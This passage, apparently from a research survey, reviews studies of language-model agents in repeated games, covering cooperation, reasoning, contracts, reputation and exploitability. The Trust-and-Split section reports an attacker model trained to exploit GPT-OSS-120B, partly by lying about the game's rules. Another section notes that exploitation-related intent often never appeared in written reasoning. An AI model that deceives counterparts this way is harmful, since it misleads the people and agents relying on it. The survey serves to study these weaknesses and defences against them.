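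The increases suggest that a model's immediate answer can be a fixed response that has little to do with the game. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B never contributed in the Public Goods Game when it could see 80 past rounds, yet it always made the cooperative choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Traveler's Dilemma. Reasoning raised its contributions from 0 to 53 percent. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest worst-case falls, at 17 and 5 points. Both are reasoning models and may keep reasoning even when the prompt forbids them to explain their answers, so the comparison may be weaker for them.

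In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reasoning agents also responded to whether cooperation could benefit them. When agents could see no past rounds, they cooperated 87 to 100 percent of the time without reasoning, depending on the model, and only 3 to 82 percent with it. A counterpart with no memory can't punish defection, so a self-interested agent has no reason to cooperate. The agents that didn't reason usually cooperated anyway, with nothing to protect them from exploitation. Once both sides could see one past round, every model cooperated at least 99 percent of the time while reasoning.

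### Developer and generation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, ten of which measure cooperation. Most games last ten rounds, and the prompt states the number in advance. Affonso labeled the options with neutral letters and shuffled their order, which removes the first-option problem in Li and Shirado's design.

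Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Reasoning models seem able to fall almost anywhere in the range. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro are both reasoning models, although Affonso lists neither as a thinking model, and they cooperated 1.5 percent and 56.2 percent of the time, respectively.

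Some of these gaps may reflect different opponents. The smaller models played each other as well as simple programmed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while nine larger ones played only the programmed strategies, once each per game. The most relevant comparison, between three pairs of models with and without thinking, avoids this problem because they all played the same set of matches. The table gives their cooperation rates in percent, with the rate without thinking listed first.

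| Models compared | Overall | After the counterpart cooperated | After the counterpart defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off and on | 39.8 → 39.3 | 68.5 → 67.9 | 5.1 → 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | 28.5 → 26.5 | 54.0 → 50.1 | 11.1 → 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 31.0 → 36.6 | 54.8 → 50.7 | 8.8 → 22.8 |

Thinking made almost no difference to overall cooperation in the first two pairs, and the changes it did make mostly helped protect the agent. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash was much less likely to cooperate with a counterpart that had just defected, but only slightly less likely to return cooperation. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated more than its ordinary model, V3, because it was more than twice as likely to cooperate after a defection. This is worrying because a counterpart that defects repeatedly would get more out of R1 than out of V3.

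These small differences are consistent with the large falls in the earlier experiments. Affonso let models write text before choosing even when thinking was off, and collected more than half a million of these passages. The experiment therefore compared some reasoning with more reasoning. If most of the change comes with the first few steps of reasoning, as it did for GPT-4o, adding a thinking mode to a model that already writes out its reasoning should do little. Tewolde and colleagues likewise found that recent models defect in one-shot dilemmas with or without a thinking mode.

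Gemini 2.0 Flash's cooperation depended heavily on the set-up. It cooperated in 96 to 100 percent of Li and Shirado's trials without reasoning, but in only 13 percent of first rounds in Affonso's games, when it had nothing to retaliate against. The announced last round, the shuffled options and the room to write could each have contributed to the gap. DeepSeek-V3 was similarly inconsistent. It cooperated in 3 percent of Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemmas but never free-rode in the game with sanctions.

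When the last round is known in advance, a counterpart can also defect in it without facing retaliation, which exploits any model that is still cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth and last round. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54 percent in the ninth round to zero in the tenth. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 47 to 1.5 percent between the same rounds, so a model evidently doesn't need a thinking mode to play the last round differently.

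### Possible explanations

Reasoning may lead a model to recognise a famous game and give the textbook answer, which is to defect in a social dilemma played only once. The rationales that mention the Nash equilibrium are consistent with this. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the payoffs and retold their game as a story, Llama-3.3-70B kept cooperating and o1-mini kept defecting. Changing the story doesn't change the incentives, so a model may still work out the same answer without recognising the game.

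Liu and colleagues' experiment is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Their agents expect almost 100 further rounds, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma a defector gains 100 points once but could lose 100 in every later round if its counterpart stops cooperating. Standard game theory allows lasting cooperation in such a game. Most models achieved it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but several stopped cooperating in the other games when they reasoned over a long history. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents use their reasoning to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

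Instructions to maximize payoffs don't explain the drop in cooperation by themselves either. Liu and colleagues gave the same instruction with and without reasoning, and the o1-mini agents became free-riders without any stated goal. Reasoning might still make a model follow such an instruction more thoroughly. Testing this would require varying both the goal and the reasoning in the same experiment. Affonso planned to vary the goals but didn't run those conditions at scale.

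An explanation based on training fits more of the evidence. It would explain why Qwen3-30B stopped cooperating when it reasoned while Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, and why successive models from OpenAI and Google moved in opposite directions. Reasoning models also differ when they have nothing to gain by defecting. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), a study of collaboration in which agents lose nothing by helping, OpenAI's o3 reasoned about withholding far more than other reasoning models did.

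The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who retrained Mistral-7B on 1,751 passages of reasoning from Public Goods Games, selected because they focused on future rounds and mutual benefit. The retrained model still reasoned before each move, but with 80 rounds of history its contributions in that game rose from 50 to 99.9 percent. Cooperation also rose from 35 to 100 percent in the Trust Game and from 17 to 96 percent in the Traveler's Dilemma, though the training data included neither game. The researchers selected passages for their style, without looking at the final move, but 98 percent of them ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

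That possibility matters for exploitability because the retrained model played only copies of itself. In such matches, an agent that always cooperates would score as well as one that reciprocates.

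## Do reasoning agents sustain cooperation when they meet again or can sign contracts?

An agent that defects in a one-off dilemma may be reasoning correctly, since nothing in such a game rewards it for cooperating. To test whether it can also reason its way to cooperation, researchers have to change the rules so that cooperating with a willing partner is in its own interest. CoopEval (Tewolde et al., ICML 2026) compares four such changes, called mechanisms: meeting the same partner repeatedly, seeing each new partner's record, delegating the decision to a mediator, and signing a contract.

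### How each mechanism makes cooperation pay

The Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier can show how all four work. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Suppose two players repeat the game, with probability $\delta$ of another round after each one, and both cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. A player who defects gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 in every later round. On average $\delta/(1-\delta)$ rounds are still to come, so defecting has no net benefit on average if $\delta$ is at least 1/2. CoopEval sets $\delta$ to 0.8, so a defector gives up 4 points on average to gain 1. The players must not know which round is the last, or they could reason backward from it as in Selten's chain-store game.

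With reputation, players change partners every round but can look up each new partner's past moves, so a player who defects now loses the cooperation of future partners. But on a simple record, a player who defects against a known cheat looks just like a cheat. One remedy is to count a defection against a player only if their partner was in good standing at the time. This requires more information, because players also need to see the records of their partner's earlier partners.

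A mediator moves on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a rule that all players know in advance. A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects if only one does. If the counterpart delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by moving independently. If the counterpart doesn't delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting, so the agent still keeps its security level of 1. An agent that delegates loses this protection if the mediator cooperates even for a lone delegator, because the counterpart can then defect and leave it with 0.

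Contracts change the payoffs. Suppose both players sign a contract that requires anyone who defects to give the other player 2 points. The table lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0 + 2 = 2, 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Agent defects | 3 − 2 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 | 1, 1 |

If both agents defect, their payments cancel out. An agent earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its counterpart does, so the contract raises its security level from 1 to 2. Any penalty above 1 point would make cooperation the better move. Signing is also rational, because the contract takes effect only if both agents sign, and without it each can expect 1.

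Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version of these arguments. Each mechanism can sustain, in a subgame perfect equilibrium, any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, this holds when future rounds are likely enough and players can see full enough records. But constant defection also remains an equilibrium, with everyone refusing to sign if there is a contract. Self-interested agents can therefore sustain cooperation, but it takes an experiment to find out whether language models do.

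### Six models under four mechanisms

CoopEval tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, which counts as two models. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Public Goods Game, the Traveler's Dilemma, and the Trust Game, with prompts to maximize their own points. Every pairing, or trio in the Public Goods Game, played three times, except in the reputation condition, where partners rotated. Before playing with a mediator or contract, each agent proposed a design, and the agents then voted on which one to use.

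Without a mechanism, the recent models nearly always defected. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, which lowered its score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it averaged 0.72 points, although defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1.

The table below shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents earned, averaged over the four games. A score of 0 means they earned what they would have if everyone had defected, and 100 means they earned what they would have if everyone had cooperated. The scores don't measure how often the agents cooperated.

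| Mechanism | All six models | After selection | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning off | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 | 13 | 9 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23 | – | 9 | 15 |
| Reputation, simple record | 32 | – | 20 | 28 |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 | 65 | 63 |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 | 85 | 87 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 | 114 | 106 |

Contracts and mediators worked best. One good proposal was usually enough, because agents could vote for any agent's proposal. In the Public Goods Game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a good mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move, then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Foster found the opposite mistake in a game where randomising was right.

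Contracts also gave agents a new way to lose, because payments can move earnings from one player to another. These transfers are also why Gemini could score above 100. In the Public Goods Game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by refusing to sign and keeping its money. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets when everyone contributes. The margin of error on Claude's figure is 0.62, so a few bad matches could explain the low average, but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

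A simulation of selection started with equal shares of the six models and let users switch to better-earning ones over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was eliminated and earnings fell to barely above the level of mutual defection. With repetition, a mediator or a contract, earnings rose to nearly the maximum, because exploiting others became less profitable as easily exploited models became rare. In the Public Goods Game with contracts, for example, Qwen3-30B fell from second place to second from last as those models declined. The simulation only changes how common each existing model is, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained new models to win these games.

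### Changing partners

Cooperation depended heavily on meeting the same partner again. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents averaged 1.77 points per round with a fixed partner and 1.41 when partners changed but agents had a simple record of each one. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the same change lowered the average from 3.08 to 2.12, slightly below the 2.19 that agents earned with no mechanism.

The agents seem to have used the records mainly as a reason to distrust partners. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Adding information about earlier partners, which in theory lets agents tell justified defections from unprovoked ones, made results slightly worse. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories badly. This fits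 Liu and colleagues' finding that agents stopped cooperating when they reasoned over many past rounds.

Average earnings in the Prisoner's Dilemma with simple records fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 percent. This is odd, because agents have more reason to protect their reputations when they are more likely to play again. With a fixed partner, the chance of another round made little difference, which is at least partly reasonable because all the values tested were above the threshold of 1/2.

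*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) examined such adjustments more systematically. The researchers inferred the strategies of five leading models in a neutrally worded repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then varied the payoffs, the chance of another round, the framing, and whether players knew when the game would end. They compared the resulting changes with intuition, evolutionary game theory and human behaviour. Every model did well on many of these tests, but none was consistent across all of them. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent that reciprocates sensibly under one set of rules will do so under another.

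CoopEval directly compares reasoning with no reasoning only in its two Gemini columns. The differences go in both directions, and all are about the size of the reported margins of error or smaller. Further runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma suggest that Gemini may earn less with reasoning when partners change and come with the fuller records. It earned more without reasoning in four of the five settings tested, in one case 1.89 points per round versus 1.36. With simple records, neither version was consistently ahead. Each setting had only three runs, so the safest reading is that reasoning affected Gemini's results much less than the choice of mechanism did.

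### False reputations and friendly faces

The records in CoopEval are true, but a real counterpart may have a reputation it doesn't deserve, or express regret that doesn't predict what it will do next. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* tests how much such signals affect a model compared with the counterpart's actual moves.

Each model played 20 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a scripted counterpart. The prompt described the counterpart as cooperative, competitive or unknown. The script was either generous, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection, or extortionate, cooperating just often enough to keep the model cooperating while never earning less than the model. After each round the model saw a picture of the counterpart's face. Cooperative faces looked happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model, competitive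 faces showed the reverse, and neutral faces showed no emotion. The experiment included every combination of description, script and face, so counterparts with friendly descriptions or faces were often extortionate.

The study compared three older models without reasoning to three newer reasoning models. The table shows how strongly each feature affected cooperation, measured by partial eta squared on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the share of variation in cooperation that a feature accounts for after excluding variation due to the other features.

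| Models compared | Actual strategy | Reputation | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.96 → 0.95 | 0.17 → 0.39 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.32 → 0.86 | 0.14 → 0.24 | 0.11 → 0.04 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | 0.72 → 0.69 | 0.66 → 0.25 | 0.03 → 0.01 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning models gave more weight to the counterpart's strategy, because its overall effect rose from 0.56 for the older models to 0.84, but among individual models it rose only for Gemini. The 0.56 also includes human players, whose choices depended much less on strategy (0.18). The effect of reputation more than doubled for Claude and fell by more than half for GPT. These numbers therefore don't support a general shift from signals to evidence, although all three reasoning models responded strongly to what their counterparts did.

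That response limits what a liar can gain. The reasoning models cooperated in 91 percent of rounds with generous counterparts and 18 percent with extortionate ones. Tit-for-tat was the simple rule that best described how all three models played against an extortionist with a good reputation. It also best described their play against an extortionist with an unknown reputation, so by this measure the false reputation gave no extra benefit. An extortionist with a good reputation did do better than one with a bad reputation, against whom Claude and Gemini mostly defected throughout.

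A false bad reputation can do more damage, because it may stop a model from cooperating with a partner who would have reciprocated. After nineteen rounds of generous play by neutral-faced counterparts, GPT-4o cooperated in the last round with all 39 whose reputation was unknown, but with only 9 of the 39 whose reputation was bad. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically defected at first against generous counterparts with bad reputations, but soon settled into cooperation. Reasoning doesn't guarantee this change, however. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model tested in its thinking version, continued to cooperate at a low rate with counterparts who had bad reputations, even when they played generously.

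Displays of regret persuaded some of the older models to cooperate again. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so after an extortionist with a good reputation exploited it, citing that reputation and the counterpart's likely regret. In the same situation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the regretful face encouraging but defected, reasoning that otherwise the counterpart might expect to get away with more. Reasoning models still predicted more cooperation from counterparts with friendly faces, but mostly didn't act on the prediction. Gemini 3 Flash was a partial exception. In the last round against generous counterparts of unknown reputation, it cooperated with 8 of 10 who had shown cooperative emotions and with 2 of 10 who had shown competitive ones.

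A counterpart could gain more reliably by choosing when to defect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous counterparts in the last round, so a counterpart that behaved generously for 19 rounds and then defected would score 7 points in the last round instead of 5, leaving Claude with 2. GPT-5.2 always defected against the same counterparts in the last round, which protected it from this tactic but lowered its partner's score.

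These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning. The newer models also differ from the older ones in training, and they had to explain every decision, while the older models did so only in separate runs. The scripted opponents also kept to fixed strategies, whereas a determined exploiter would adjust its strategy as it learned how the model plays.

### How a wrong belief hardens

To respond to what a counterpart does, an agent has to work out what sort of player it is facing. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) follows this process sentence by sentence in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open-weight model. The model played 250 games of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 50 against each of five fixed strategies. Players earned 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and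 5 for defecting alone. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the model knew only that there was a 70 percent chance of another round, and its prompt included only the last ten rounds.

The researchers cut off each reasoning trace after every sentence and asked the model two multiple-choice questions, one about what kind of opponent it faced and one about whether it would cooperate or defect. They used the probabilities of the possible answers to track how the model's belief and intended move developed. The table compares the readings before the first sentence and after the last. The grim opponent cooperates until the model defects once, then defects forever.

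| Opponent | Identified correctly | Probability of the best move |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Reasoning helped against four opponents and hurt against tit-for-tat. The best move against three of those four is always to defect, while the best move against tit-for-tat is to cooperate. The readings imply that, before reasoning, the model was about 70 percent likely to cooperate with any of these three or with tit-for-tat. After reasoning, it was 17 percent likely to cooperate with the constant cooperator, 6 percent with the constant defector and 35 percent with tit-for-tat. Reasoning made the model much better at defending itself and at exploiting a naive partner. It also weakened the model's habit of cooperating,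 which had suited tit-for-tat, the only one of these opponents that would have repaid cooperation.

Much of the model's apparent success against the grim opponent consists of defecting after it has triggered permanent retaliation. Defecting is the best move only after that point, and the model often triggered the retaliation early. Its average probability of defecting in the first ten rounds was 63 percent.

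Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that the model typically reviewed the history, identified the type of opponent and then calculated payoffs. Changes in its belief about the opponent tended to come before changes in its intended move. In a typical trace, that belief settled 29 percent of the way through against a constant defector, but 88 percent of the way through against tit-for-tat. In 94.6 percent of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the model had reached the right one earlier in the same trace and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

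The mistake reinforces itself over the course of a game. The model defects, tit-for-tat defects in return, and the result is a history of mutual defections, which a constant defector would also have produced. The average probability that the model gave to tit-for-tat fell from 56 percent in the first ten rounds to 43 percent in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55 to 73 percent. The model also expressed doubt less often as games went on, whether or not it was right.

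No reasoner could distinguish the two opponents using only ten rounds of mutual defection, but an agent could do so by cooperating once. It would score 1 point less in that round, and tit-for-tat would cooperate in the next. With a 70 percent chance of another round, a player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat expects 10 points, while one who always defects expects about 7.3. The model lacked a reason to test its belief, and it could not have found one by analyzing the same history further.

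Some of the suspicion never appeared in the written reasoning. The researchers used a tool that estimates, from a model's internal activity, which words it is disposed to produce. In about 74 percent of the rounds where the tool detected words related to exploitation, those words never appeared in the written reasoning. In one tit-for-tat round, the tool detected such words 605 tokens before the reasoning mentioned the idea.

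These results come from one small model, and forcing a reasoning model to answer before it reasons may understate what it could do without reasoning. Other evidence suggests that language models can revise their view of an opponent. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with 240 classical strategies, and the models matched or outperformed the best of them. When an opponent switched strategy mid-game, the models adjusted within a few rounds. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because an opponent that switches strategy makes moves that contradict the model's old belief, whereas an agent that mistakes tit-for-tat for a constant defector keeps defecting, and tit-for-tat's defections in return seem to confirm the mistake.

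### A theorem about agents that keep learning

Game theorists have long asked whether players who learn about each other must end up in equilibrium. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) takes a classic argument that they must and extends it to language models. The result doesn't require extra training such as Advantage Alignment, which teaches agents to reciprocate.

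Kang calls an agent "reasonably reasoning" if it updates its beliefs about the other players' strategies by Bayes' rule and eventually plays almost a best response to those beliefs in the situations that actually arise. The theorem concerns infinitely repeated games in which everyone sees all past moves. If every player is reasonably reasoning and learns to predict how play will continue, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is almost surely a round after which play stays within $\varepsilon$ of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategy.

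Language models choose with some randomness, so Kang doesn't assume that they calculate an exact best response. Instead, the agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent, with probability equal to its current belief in it, and plays the best response to that hypothesis. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss compared with using all its beliefs at once is at most

$$D = 1 - \sum_g p(g)^2,$$

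where $p(g)$ is the probability that the agent gives to hypothesis $g$. This is the chance that two independent draws would differ. An agent torn equally between tit-for-tat and constant defection could lose up to 0.5, and one that is 90 percent sure could lose up to 0.18. As it becomes certain, the loss disappears.

The proof also assumes that an agent's initial beliefs don't rule out anything that can happen. For agents that draw hypotheses in this way, the list of hypotheses must be finite and include the opponent's true strategy, and the agents must eventually rule out, from experience, every hypothesis that would call for a different plan. The tit-for-tat games that Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran show how that last condition can fail. Once both sides are defecting, the history fits tit-for-tat and constant defection equally well, but the two call for different plans. The theorem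 also excludes a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors and Matching Pennies, in which being predictable hurts a player most.

Whether an agent can sustain cooperation depends on how far ahead it reasons. Kang also analyses agents that predict only the opponent's next move and best-respond to it, as researchers have prompted language models to do. Such agents converge to an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is mutual defection, because defecting is an agent's best response whichever move it predicts. To sustain cooperation, an agent has to compare whole plans, including how its partner will react later. Kang reports finding this difference in simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games. In the version that compares whole plans, however, the model only guesses which strategy from a list the opponent is using. Separate software then simulates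 the possible replies and chooses the best, so the result doesn't show that the model would plan this way in its own reasoning.

Reaching an equilibrium also does not guarantee cooperation. Constant defection is an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so two agents that satisfy the theorem could earn 1 point per round forever instead of the 2 they would earn by cooperating. The theorem does not limit how long convergence takes or how much an agent loses before then. It also applies only if every player keeps learning and responding as Kang describes, so it gives an agent no guarantee against a counterpart trained to exploit that agent.

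## Can an opponent be trained to exploit a reasoning model?

Kang's theorem covers agents that all learn about each other as they play. An attacker can instead learn in advance, by playing thousands of games against a copy of the agent and keeping the strategies that score best. Exploitability is defined in terms of a best response to the agent, which this training approximates. An average score, by contrast, depends on which opponents took part and whether any of them tried to find a weakness.

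An agent's results against a few opponents can fail to reveal how much it would lose to one trained to exploit it. In two-player Liar's Poker, Dewey and colleagues' agent Solly won 19 points per 100 hands from GPT-4.1 and 9 from o3, and roughly tied with elite humans. But when the researchers trained a small neural network against a frozen copy of Solly, the network won 12 points per 100 hands from it.

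### The Trust-and-Split game

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, carried out this kind of attack on language models. In their game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. The players send each other one message, then state simultaneously how many coins they want. A player who asks for $p_a$ coins while the other asks for $p_b$ receives

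$$\frac{10\,p_a}{\max(10,\;p_a+p_b)}$$

coins. Both players therefore get what they ask for if the requests add up to ten or less, and otherwise they share the coins in proportion to their requests. After each round they see both hands and both requests, so a player can punish lies and greed in later rounds.

| Requests | Points for the winning hand | Points for the losing hand |
|---|---|---|
| Winning hand asks for 10, losing hand for 0 | 100 | 0 |
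| Both ask for 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Winning hand asks for 0, losing hand for 10 | 0 | 10 |

Each player can expect to have the winning hand half the time. If both are honest and the player with the losing hand always lets the other take all ten coins, each averages 50 points per round. A player who always asks for all ten coins gets at least five, which guarantees an average of 27.5 points per round, known as the security level.

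### A small model trained against a larger one

Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an attacker, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's much larger open-weight reasoning model. The target was frozen and set to low reasoning effort. The attacker played groups of games with the same hands, and training made it more likely to repeat messages and requests from games in which it earned more than in the rest of the group.

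Averaged over three training runs, the attacker did badly at first but began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 training steps, after which its earnings rose and its target's fell. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, showed the same pattern after about 150 steps. That run took roughly 56 hours on one GPU and \$300 in OpenAI fees.

The attacker's method included lying about the rules. In one type of exchange, both players know that GPT-OSS-120B holds rock and the attacker holds scissors. The attacker claims that scissors beat rock, that it therefore values the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepts this, although it could tell that the claim is false without any hidden information. In an example that Piche and colleagues examined, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about arithmetic and did not consider whether the other player might be deceiving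 it.

The payoffs suggest that the attacker profited more from rounds where it really had the winning hand than from lying. In those rounds, a target that gives way raises the attacker's payoff from 50 to 100. If the target instead believes a lie and asks for nothing, the attacker's payoff rises only from 5 to 10, while the target's falls from 50 to 0. The attacker can make the larger gain without lying, as long as the target keeps giving way to a player who never does the same in return. GPT-OSS-120B could therefore have protected itself by checking the claim about the rules, or by tracking how the attacker had behaved in earlier rounds.

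Greedy opponents can also arise without anyone planning an attack. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against copies of themselves, rewarding each copy for its own earnings, and all the models became greedy. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully and then asked for everything.

### Training an agent to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues' defence was to train an agent with Advantage Alignment, a method that an overlapping team had developed for small neural networks. It begins with the *advantage* of a move, written $A_t$, which is how much more a player earned from round $t$ onwards than in other games with the same hands. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if the agent's own advantage, $A_t^1$, is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a term that includes the other player's advantage, $A_t^2$:

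$$C_t^1 = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k^1$$

The sum is over the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with the discount factor $\gamma$ giving recent rounds more weight. The constant $\beta$ sets how much the extra term counts. Training favours moves that help the other player when the sum is positive, meaning the agent has been doing well, and moves that hurt the other player when it is negative.

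For example, suppose $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and a generous request has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +4 for the other player. If the agent's advantage in the only previous round was +2, the request's total credit is $-1 + 0.9 \times 4 \times 1.8 = 5.48$, so training makes it more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the credit is −7.48, and training makes the same request less likely. The agent therefore learns to return good treatment and punish bad treatment. Training requires the other player's payoffs, but the finished agent can play without them.

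The table compares agents based on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in average points per round.

| Reward in training | Against a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players' earnings | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Own earnings only (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained to maximize joint earnings did almost perfectly together, but against a greedy agent they earned well below 27.5, the amount an agent can guarantee itself. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment kept most of the gains from cooperation and fell only about 1 point below that amount. When Piche and colleagues trained new attackers against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, the attackers learned to cooperate because that earned them the most. Telling the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's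 Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in Trust-and-Split.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split training runs ended in greedy play. Assuming those two earned 27.5 points against copies of themselves, the other six averaged about 46. All three runs with Olmo 3 7B, a model from a different family, broke down after about 400 steps, and its outputs became malformed. The training settings had not been adjusted for that model.

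### Would more reasoning have helped?

A 7-billion-parameter model that was not trained to reason at length resisted an attack that worked on GPT-OSS-120B, a larger reasoning model. The smaller model had practised the game and GPT-OSS-120B had not, so this doesn't show that reasoning is useless. It also doesn't show that reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B exploitable, because Piche and colleagues tested it only at low effort, not with reasoning off or at high effort. With more effort, it might have checked the claim about scissors or just done more arithmetic.

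To test whether more reasoning makes a model more or less exploitable, researchers would have to train a separate attacker against the same model at each effort level. An attacker trained against low effort could fail at high effort because the weakness it exploits is gone, even though a new attacker could find another. No published study appears to have done this.

Studies that vary reasoning effort against ordinary opponents find that more effort helps, though often not by much. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that GPT-5 nano, one of the models that Piche and colleagues exploited at low effort, chose an optimal move in tic-tac-toe 73 percent of the time at low effort and 88 percent at high effort. High effort used about seven times as many tokens. Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information and no messages, so this result is weak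 evidence about whether effort helps a model resist deception.

*GENSTRAT* is more relevant to this question because its betting games have hidden cards. In its paired comparison, higher reasoning effort increased winnings for all four model families, by 0.06 to 0.53 chips per game. Only the largest gain, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was statistically significant, and it came from only three games.

High reasoning effort also doesn't make up for a lack of task-specific training. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained to bargain captured more than twice as much of the available gains as GPT-5.4 at high effort. This compares how well the two models negotiate, not whether one can be trained to exploit the other.

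### Poker against a near-perfect opponent

Two-player poker is zero-sum, so equilibrium play gives a clear standard, and that play requires mixing. Suppose that, in a simplified last round of betting, a player bets an amount equal to the pot and the opponent holds a hand that beats only a bluff. Calling risks one pot to win two. If a share $b$ of such bets are bluffs, calling earns $2b - (1-b) = 3b - 1$ pots on average, which is zero when $b = 1/3$. If the player never bluffs, the opponent can safely fold every time, and if half of the bets are bluffs, the opponent gains an average of half a pot per call.

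Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, argue that fluent poker talk often doesn't lead to sound play because forum posts and coaching examples usually explain one memorable decision, while equilibrium depends on how often a player takes each action across all the hands they might hold. When the researchers gave eight language model set-ups short rules extracted from a poker solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies, the average distance between the models' action probabilities and the solver's fell by about half.

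*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against a near-equilibrium program. It measured losses in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand) per 100 hands, adjusted for luck. GPT-5.3 lost 16 at extra-high reasoning effort and 18.2 at high effort. The difference is within the margin of error, though extra-high effort cost 3.6 times as much to run. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning lost 107.9, more than the 64.6 lost by a program that always folds. But it is a smaller model than GPT-5.3, so reasoning may not explain the gap between them. Grok 4 lost 60 even at high effort.

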